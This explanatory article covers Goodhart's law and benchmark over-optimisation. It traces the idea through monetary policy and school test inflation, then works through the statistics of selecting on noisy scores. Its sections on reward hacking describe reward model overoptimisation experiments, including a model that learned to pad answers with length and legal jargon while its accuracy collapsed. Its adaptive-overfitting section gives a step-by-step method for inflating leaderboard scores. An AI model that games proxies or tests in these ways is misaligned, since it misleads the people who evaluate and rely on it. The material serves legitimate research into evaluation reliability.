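# Goodhart's law and benchmark over-optimisation: why high test scores often fail to carry over

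## What Goodhart's law says and what a benchmark measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic which tracks something well tends to track it less well once people use it to guide their decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and writers on education, public administration and computer science have since applied it to measures in their own fields. In artificial intelligence the measure is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, such as the ability to write working software. Developers choose training data, designs and settings partly by their effect on these scores. This can lead to benchmark over-optimisation, in which a score rises faster than the ability behind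 it. The practical question is how much of the rise would also appear on a test nobody had prepared for.

### Three versions of the law

In the early 1970s many central banks began to target the growth of the money supply as a way to control inflation, which they could not set directly. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, dates the British change to 1971 and calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart later recalled, in a piece that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as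 targets. He had stated this as a law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart meant his law as a joke, based on what he called "limited empirical observation". There were also other explanations for the evidence. The oil shock of 1973–74, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the relationships he observed anyway, and a measure chosen for its steady record will usually look less steady afterwards, even if nobody uses it as a target. Goodhart suggested two mechanisms. People have a reason to change their behaviour to meet a target that is meant to control it. The authorities also want to claim success, so they may ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the figures.

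A later British episode has clearer numbers. In March 1980 the government set a target of 7 to 11 per cent a year for the growth of sterling M3, which comprised the public's cash and UK residents' sterling deposits, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (Hansard, 1980). By December the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, put the underlying rate at about 20 per cent (Hansard, 1980). The following March he conceded that growth had been "well outside" the range, but said in the same speech that the country was "well ahead in the battle against inflation" (Hansard, 1981). If both statements were right, sterling M3 had become a poor guide to inflation, at least over that period. Howe blamed special circumstances and kept the measure as his yardstick. Goodhart's sentence covers this failure as well as inflated test scores, though it looks different because the government missed its target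 for the proxy while, by its own account, doing well on what it cared about.

Most people quote a different sentence, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the spread of audit procedures through British universities. It draws on *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996), which had already generalised Goodhart's point from money to every measure that becomes a target. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell one student from another.

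The American psychologist Donald Campbell was working on a similar idea at about the same time as Goodhart, and probably before him. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors taught struggling children in Texarkana schools and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but Campbell added that people still disagreed about whether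 it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar items from other tests.

The three claims overlap but differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which can fail without anyone behaving dishonestly. Strathern's is about the measure itself, which stops being a good measure altogether. Campbell's is a matter of degree, since the damage grows as more depends on the number, and only Campbell adds that the activity being measured also gets worse. For AI benchmarks, Goodhart's claim is a reason to check whether scores still predict performance elsewhere, and Campbell's is a reason to check also whether research effort has drifted towards whatever the tests reward. Later writers have split Goodhart's law into four variants by mechanism. None of the three original statements gives a size for the effect, and Strathern's wording suggests that a targeted measure becomes useless,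 which is a stronger claim than the evidence from schools supports.

### From test questions to a score

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its internal settings to improve its outputs on a set of examples, called the training data. The developer then runs the trained model on a test set, a collection of questions that should not have been in the training data. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer is correct, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. The test set is kept out of training because a model that had memorised the answers could score 100% without being able to do anything else.

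Benchmark scores have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus recounts how a poor showing on a speech-recognition benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long slump in AI funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the revival. Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist Pavlus interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers have long treated the measure as a target, and much of the field's progress came about that way.

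A score on a few hundred or a few thousand questions can be used to estimate how a model would do on questions outside the set, just as an opinion poll can be used to estimate the views of people who weren't polled. If the test questions are a random sample from a large population of possible questions, and the model would answer a fraction *p* of that population correctly, then the score on *n* questions estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model with a true rate of 85% and a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so about 95 samples in 100 would give a score within roughly 2 points of the true rate. With only 100 questions, the margin is about 7 points.

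The population of questions, together with how often each kind occurs in it, is called the distribution. The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the benchmark's questions came. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 90% of one-step arithmetic problems and 40% of problems with several steps scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 on a benchmark where 80% of the questions have one step. If 80% of its users' problems have several steps and the rest have one, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 on those. Both figures are accurate, and the difference doesn't come from cheating. A larger test set would only make the estimate of 80 more precise. If users bring a third kind of problem that is missing from the benchmark, which researchers call out of distribution, the score by itself gives no estimate of how the model will do on it.

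The guarantee also requires that the test questions had no influence on the model. The calculation is invalid if the answers were in the training data, or if the developer tried fifty versions of the model and kept whichever scored highest.

### School tests and the audit test

Schools met this problem well before AI developers did, and education researchers found a way to measure it. In the 1980s, many American states and districts began holding teachers and schools accountable for test results, and scores rose so widely that almost every state could report that its pupils were above the national average. This was partly because test publishers had calculated that average years earlier, from pupils tested at the time. Schools may also have been teaching to the particular test.

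Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tried to separate the two in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers called Test C, until the spring of 1986, and another with a similar format, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools as an audit test, which is a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

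The results are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national midpoint for third-graders tested in spring and each tenth is one month of schooling. In mathematics, the published median for schools was 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C. It fell to 3.7 when Test B replaced it, then climbed back to about 4.3 by 1990. On Test C, however, the 1990 median was only 3.83, about four months below the 1986 result. Rescoring Test C against newer norms, to make it comparable with Test B, lowered the 1990 figure to 3.7, six months below what the district was reporting. In 5 of the 36 schools, the Test C result was at least a year lower than the Test B result, and in one it was more than three years lower.

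Those four lost months show that skill at one test had not transferred to another ordinary test of the same subject. They do not necessarily mean that pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986. The schools had spent years getting used to Test C by 1986, so that year's result may itself have been too high.

Children may not try hard on a test that has no consequences. To check this, the researchers gave a different sample of about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions built to the same plan, a few weeks after the official sitting. They also wrote an alternate test that covered the content of Test B with open-ended questions and other unfamiliar formats. Because these formats are harder for everyone, they calibrated this test in two other districts before comparing scores. The gaps below are between the same pupils' results on Test B and on the second test, in national percentile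 points.

| Second test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Test C, the district's old test | −16 | −4 | −13 |
| Alternate test, same content in other formats | −15 | −7 | not tested |

Scores on the parallel form barely moved, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gaps in the other two rows. However, the benefit of practice in a second sitting could have hidden a small loss of motivation, and Koretz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the two. The first row also shows that pupils did just as well on new questions, as long as the questions followed the plan of Test B. Teachers had apparently prepared pupils for the kind of question Test B contains rather than drilling the exact items, so a check using only fresh questions of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

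The evidence for reading is weaker. Results on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, as in mathematics, yet in 1990 the median pupil had the same grade equivalent on both tests. Changes in who attended the schools do not seem to explain the pattern, since the typical school's minority enrolment changed by less than 2 percentage points over the period. The findings were preliminary and covered one grade in one district. Richard Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objected that claims about score inflation rely heavily on this single study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests, which no outsider can check. That is a fair objection to generalising from the study, but it does not readily explain a gap of 16 points in mathematics next to a gap of zero.

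Kentucky is a larger and more ambiguous case. The state promised teachers money for better results on its own test, KIRIS. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at every level of schooling, with the largest in reading and mathematics. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. These opinions are only indirect evidence. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers on the 1991 study, argued in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that independent confirmation of what pupils have learned is more compelling.

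The natural check on Kentucky's gains was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and carries no rewards for their schools. RAND's follow-up study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, examined how much of the KIRIS gains reflected real learning and how much was inflation. Kentucky's fourth-graders did improve in reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, but the gain was disputed because the state had left a larger share of pupils out of the 1998 sample, many of them with disabilities. Leaving out weaker readers raises an average without anyone reading better. Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' results on the state test to estimate how they would have scored on NAEP. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that the gain was the same size after this correction.

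Kentucky's fourth-graders probably did read better in 1998. The statistically significant rise on the audit test indicates some improvement, but not whether it made up most of the gain on KIRIS or only a small part. Audit test results can also be distorted, in this case by a change in which students took the test.

### The share of the gain carried over

The school studies used several second tests, some much closer to the original than others, and the same is true in AI. It helps to arrange them by distance from the benchmark:

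1. the benchmark's own questions;
2. fresh questions of the same kind, written or collected to match the benchmark in content and difficulty;
3. different tasks that need the same skill;
4. real use, where the skill has to produce something that somebody wants.

In the 1991 study, the parallel form is on the second rung, and Test C and the alternate test are on the third. A drop in scores between the first and second rungs suggests that the system has been fitted to particular questions. When scores drop only at the third rung, as they did in that district's mathematics results, the preparation was for a type of question. A drop at the fourth may have little to do with preparation, since real work usually requires other abilities too.

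To put a number on the loss, divide the improvement on the second test by the improvement on the benchmark. The result is the share of the gain carried over. Suppose that a developer retrains a model and tests it before and after, with these invented results:

| Test | Before | After | Gain | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60 | 85 | 25 | |
| Fresh questions of the same kind | 60 | 75 | 15 | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |
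| Changed task needing the same skill | 50 | 55 | 5 | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |

The model has improved at everything, but someone who cares about the changed task and looks only at the benchmark score would expect a 25-point gain on that task and get 5.

Suppose a second model also goes from 60 to 85 on the benchmark, and from 45 to 70 on a set of fresh questions. After retraining, it scores 15 points lower on the fresh questions than on the benchmark, a wider gap than the first model's 10. Yet it gained 25 points on both tests, so the share carried over is 100%. The fresh questions were harder by the same 15 points before and after the retraining. Reporting only that the model "drops 15 points on new questions" would be accurate but misleading about whether the retraining had worked. Judging that requires at least two scores on each test, one from before the retraining and one from after, and many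 published comparisons have only one.

The share is unstable when the gain on the benchmark is small. With 1,000 questions per test, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points, which is tolerable for a gain of 25 points but too large for a gain of 2. The share also depends on the scale used to measure gains. In the second example, the model gained 25 points on both tests, but this removed 63% of its errors on the benchmark (25 of 40 points) and only 45% on the fresh questions (25 of 55). Measured by errors removed, it improved less on the fresh questions. Percentage points are the usual choice because they are simple, but they are least trustworthy when scores on one of the two tests are close to the maximum.

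## Why selecting for a high score overstates what was selected

Choosing a model for its high benchmark score can lead to overstating its ability, even if nobody prepared the model for the test. Scores reflect luck and other influences as well as ability, and choosing the highest score favours all of them. In mild cases, readers need only discount the model's lead by some fraction. In bad cases, stricter selection yields models that are no better than average. Which case applies depends mainly on how often scores contain very large errors and whether those errors tend to occur in weaker models.

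### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), sorts the failures into four variants by what breaks the link between proxy and goal. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither stated his law formally.

An imperfect proxy is enough to produce the regressional variant, because selecting for a high score also selects for whatever noise raised it. If a developer tests fifty equally able models, for example, the one with the luckiest set of questions comes first.

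In the extremal variant, selection reaches a range where the observed relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, longer answers may well be better, so a grader that favours length ranks these models sensibly, but it also gives top marks to a model that answers a simple question with ten pages. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range where people had data, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Alternatively, the relationship itself may change past some point. For example, a wind gauge may track damage well in ordinary weather but be a poor guide to storm damage because it reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

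Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a developer who trains a model on the answer format of a multiple-choice benchmark can raise its score without teaching it more about the subject. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, that source of correlation changes and one score probably becomes a worse guide to the other, though the pupils may still be better off.

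In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own goals acts on the proxy, knowing how others will use it. A company that knows customers choose from a leaderboard might submit several versions of its model and publish only the best result. The Texarkana contractors who taught the answers to the final test are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the closest to Campbell's law.

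The four variants often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the same taxonomy, treats the regressional variant as the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. It compares the extremal variant to extrapolating beyond the data, where changes can be sharp and are harder to anticipate.

### How much of a lead is ability

The size of the discount follows from a short calculation. Write a model's score *S* as the sum of its ability *A* and an error *E*:

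*S* = *A* + *E*

We assume that ability is normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean μ across the models being compared. We also assume that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of ability, so a strong model is as likely as a weak one to get a lucky score. We want the expected ability of a model whose score is *s*.

Subtract some fraction *k* of the score from the ability, leaving *A* − *kS*. The covariance of this remainder with the score, which measures how far the two vary together, is var(*A*) − *k*(var(*A*) + var(*E*)), where var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. It is zero when

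*k* = var(*A*) / (var(*A*) + var(*E*)).

Because everything here is normal, zero covariance means that the remainder is independent of the score. Its expected value is therefore μ − *k*μ whatever the score happens to be. Adding *ks* back gives

expected ability = μ + *k*(*s* − μ).

The expected lead in ability is the lead in score multiplied by *k*, which is less than 1 if there is any error. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points and errors have a standard deviation of 4. Then *k* = 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.8, and a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected ability 16 points above average. The abilities of models with that score vary around this figure with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so 95% of them are between 9 and 23 points above average in ability.

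On a new test with independent errors, the same model would lead by 16 points on average, so 80% of its lead would carry over. The other 4 points would disappear even though the model is unchanged and nobody cheated.

On a 100-question test that a model answers with 80% accuracy, chance in the choice of questions produces an error of 4 points. With 1,000 questions, the error falls to about 1.3 points and the expected lead rises from 16 points to 19.5. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce errors that come from the kind of question, such as a format that happens to suit one model.

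The discount also depends on which models are compared. Among a few leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same 4-point error gives *k* = 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so a 5-point lead in score corresponds to an expected lead of 1 point in ability. A benchmark that reliably separates strong models from weak ones may therefore be a poor guide to how the strongest models rank.

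If every model has the same error variance, discounting leaves the ranking unchanged, and the top scorer still has the largest expected lead. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A model that scores 21 points above average on a test with an 8-point error has an expected lead of 10.5 points, compared with 16 for the earlier model.

### When large errors are too common

In the normal model, a higher score always implies higher expected ability, so stricter selection always helps somewhat. This depends on the errors having a thin tail, meaning that very large ones almost never occur. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a normal error exceeds 20 points in about one in 3.5 million models. Large errors are also rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but their frequency falls more slowly with size than any exponential function. Under a power law, for example, doubling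 the size of an error always divides its frequency by the same number.

A very high score requires high ability, a large error or some of each. When errors are normally distributed, such a score most likely comes from a mixture of the two, so raising the cut-off keeps raising the average ability of the models above it. When errors have a much heavier tail than ability, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional ability, so past some point, raising the cut-off mainly selects models with larger errors.

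Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so their errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but a few badly inflated scores have much the same effect over the range that matters. Suppose the average score is 50, with standard deviations of 8 and 4 as before, but one model in 1,000 gets an extra 40 points for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as leaked answers. The table gives the average ability of the models scoring above each cut-off, in points above the mean for all models.

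| Cut-off score | Normal errors only | One model in 1,000 gains 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 70 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 80 | 25.9 | 9.3 |
| 90 | 33.5 | 5.9 |

The inflated models have little effect at cut-offs up to 70. At a cut-off of 90, they make up more than 99% of the models selected, and the average ability of those selected is about a third of what it was at 70. The correlation between score and ability across all models is 0.89 with or without the inflated ones, so a high overall correlation is weak evidence that the highest scores reflect ability.

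In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove results of this kind for several distributions. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, and in most of the paper they assume that the goal and the error are independent. They then study the candidates with the highest proxy values as selection becomes stricter.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
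|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, while its correlation with the proxy falls very slowly to zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the goal | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law, heavier tail than the goal | The correlation becomes negative |

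These correlations are only among the selected candidates. They can become negative because when a power-law error exceeds a given size, the average excess is proportional to that size. Suppose the average excess is half that size. Candidates that need an error of 10 to pass the cut-off will, if they pass, score 5 above it on average, while worse candidates that need an error of 20 will score 10 above it. Among those that pass, the worse candidates therefore tend to have higher scores.

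El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that when the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal. They also calculate that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. In their example where the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, selection becomes harmful only when it is narrowed to around one candidate in four million.

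With normal distributions, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the highest scores, but selection still works, so whether this counts as Goodhart's law depends on the definition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a vanishing correlation the weak form of the law and a negative one the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefined the terms by what happens to the goal. In the benign case, the correlation disappears but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal never exceeds some level below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. If a benchmark failed in the benign way, its score could no longer rank the best models, but all of them would still be good.

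Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If both are normal, with covariance *c* between them and more variance in the goal than in the error, the discount becomes

*k* = (var(*A*) + *c*) / (var(*A*) + var(*E*) + 2*c*).

With *c* = 0 this is the earlier formula. In the running example, a correlation of +0.5 between ability and error makes *c* = 16 and *k* = 0.71, so the 20-point lead is worth about 14 points. With a correlation of −0.5 it is worth the full 20, and the failure is benign in both cases. They also constructed a strong case in which heavy-tailed errors are largest where the goal is lowest, so that selection drives the goal down to its minimum. There the decline is faster when the error has a thinner tail, which reverses the usual rule that heavier tails are worse. This is only one example, but it shows that tail weight alone doesn't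 determine how bad the damage is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives conditions for both outcomes. Suppose the error is again independent of true usefulness, and we select everything whose proxy exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness has a sufficiently thinner tail, average usefulness eventually falls back to its level without selection as the threshold rises, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and usefulness has no upper limit, average usefulness grows without bound as the threshold rises.

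Whether the error is independent of usefulness matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, usefulness is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose usefulness is within one unit of the average, and zero for everyone else. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of usefulness. But as the threshold rises, the average usefulness of the selected candidates approaches one unit above the mean instead of growing without bound, because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an ordinary candidate with a large error than from an extraordinary candidate with none. The paper gives the limit as the mean itself, but the most useful candidates in the error-prone group need the smallest errors to pass, so they eventually make up most of those selected.

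### An experiment with a known goal

These theories are hard to test on real benchmarks because nobody can observe the true goal directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round this by using one reward model as the true goal and others as proxies for it. A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a numerical score, usually after training on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In this study, a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) replaced the people. The researchers called it the gold model and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and kept the rest for checking. Then they optimised another language model's answers against one of the small reward models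 and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model produced *n* answers to a question and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the model produced answers and training made it more likely to give answers like those that earned a higher reward, which here was the proxy score.

To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average this over the answers that the new model gives:

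KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the new probability of answer *x*, *Q* is the old one and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to answer yes and no equally often and now always answers yes, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-*n* selection has a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for *n* = 10 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

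The gold score first rose with optimisation and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

- best-of-*n* selection: gold score = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The positive numbers *a* and *b* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a gold score of *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), with a gold score of *b* times that distance. If optimisation continues, the whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and at e ≈ 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

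With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-*n* selection peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers takes much more computing but lowers the gold score only to 1.16, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The form for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*, so they tolerated more optimisation. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so the distance *d*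 is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

The regressional variant with normal errors cannot explain the fall after the peak, because under it the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They did not test this explanation directly.

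### What later work changed

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between a model and its starting point, to keep the model where the reward model is more reliable. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues later proved that such a penalty offers no guarantee when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can raise the combined probability of all answers with rewards above some high level *t* to *c*/*t*. This raises the average reward by roughly *c* or more, since each of these answers has a reward of at least *t*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such answers are not especially rare to begin with, so the KL divergence caused by the change shrinks towards zero as *t* increases. If the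 heavy tail comes from errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward this way while staying almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful.

The two open reward models Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have this problem. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found none extreme enough to exploit in this way, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Thin tails also don't explain the decline in Gao's experiment, since thin-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent, and that answers with large errors also tended to be bad.

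Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as a stand-in for the truth. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

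Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

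Under this rule, the delay in over-optimisation grows only slowly with more data. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by 40%. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* selection and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, and did not train any language model against the proxies. Their rule describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it.

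In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) reproduced the divergence between proxy and goal in a small experiment that used actual reinforcement learning and a much cruder proxy. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for citations, legal jargon and length when it answered yes-or-no legal questions. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers, because the responses grew until they reached the length limit. The share with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. The trained model was right on 66% of the questions it did answer, but it answered only about 35. Most of the lost accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model became worse at legal reasoning.

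### From theory to a real benchmark

This work doesn't imply that a proxy must fail. With normally distributed errors and the running example's figures, selection keeps 80% of the lead however strict it is. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, strict selection works very well. Even in Gao's experiment, the gold score rose before it fell, so moderate optimisation against an imperfect proxy was better than none.

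The theory also can't give the size of the effect on a particular benchmark, because the formula for *k* needs the separate variances of ability and error, and a leaderboard lists only scores, which combine the two. One way to estimate *k* is to test the same models on two versions of a benchmark. If the errors on the two versions are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals *k*. However, this method counts any error common to both versions as ability, so it would miss the kind of inflation that Koretz and colleagues found only by using a different test.

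Tails are even harder to estimate because they concern rare cases. In the earlier example, one model in 1,000 had an inflated score, so a benchmark with results for 100 models would have a 90% chance of including no such model. The curves from the reward-model experiments don't provide the missing estimates, because their coefficients come from fitting particular proxies against a known gold score, which real benchmarks don't have.

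## Using the same test set many times

When a developer picks the best model from a finished list, luck can inflate the result only once. Real development goes on for years, and each test score influences the next design. A team that gains half a point by changing a setting keeps the change and tries another, and rival teams copy the change once it is published. Each of these decisions carries a little information about the test questions into later models, so over time the test set can start to act as training data, even if no question ever leaks. Researchers call the resulting inflation adaptive overfitting. It can be enormous in theory, but researchers who looked for it on the most heavily used image benchmarks found little.

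### How large the error could be

Suppose that a developer fixes *k* models before seeing any scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one model's score on *n* questions misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores misses by that much is at most *k* times larger. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

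ε = √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, ε is 2.3 percentage points, so there is a 95% probability that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. A million models would raise ε only to 3.0 points, because *k* is inside a logarithm.

The formula no longer applies if each model depends on the scores of earlier ones, because the choice of models then depends on the test questions. A cautious fix is to count every model that the developer might have ended up testing. A score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so the 999 scores before the last model could form about 10,001^999 different sequences, each of which could lead to a different model. Replacing *k* with that number gives an error bound of 68 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. In general, this bound is √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is again the number of models tested, multiplied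 by a factor that grows very slowly with the size of the test. Here √(*k*/*n*) is 32 points.

A simple attack produces errors of the same order as the bound, so the bound is not too pessimistic. For example, a test might have 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The attacker doesn't read the questions.

1. Submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Their true accuracy is 50%, and luck spreads their scores around that with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.
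2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. All the sheets now score at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%.
3. Make a final sheet that gives the majority answer to each question.

On any one question, each sheet now has a 50.4% chance of being right, but the majority vote of 1,000 such sheets is right about 60% of the time. On new questions, the method would still get 50%.

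| Random sheets submitted | Final score on the test | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |

When *k* is much smaller than *n*, the inflation is about √(*k*/*n*)/π. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced an attack of this kind for machine-learning competitions. Only the final sheet uses the earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score.

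### Limiting what each score reveals

The attack works because every score reveals something about the hidden answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed putting an algorithm between the developer and the test set (also called a holdout set). The algorithm compares each model's performance on the training data and the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which gives the developer almost no new information about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Here it ensures that replacing a single test question would barely change the figures returned, so a developer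 can't fit a model to particular questions.

According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the number of times a developer can safely use such a holdout grows roughly with the square of its size. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can keep answers accurate for more adaptive questions than about the square of the holdout's size.

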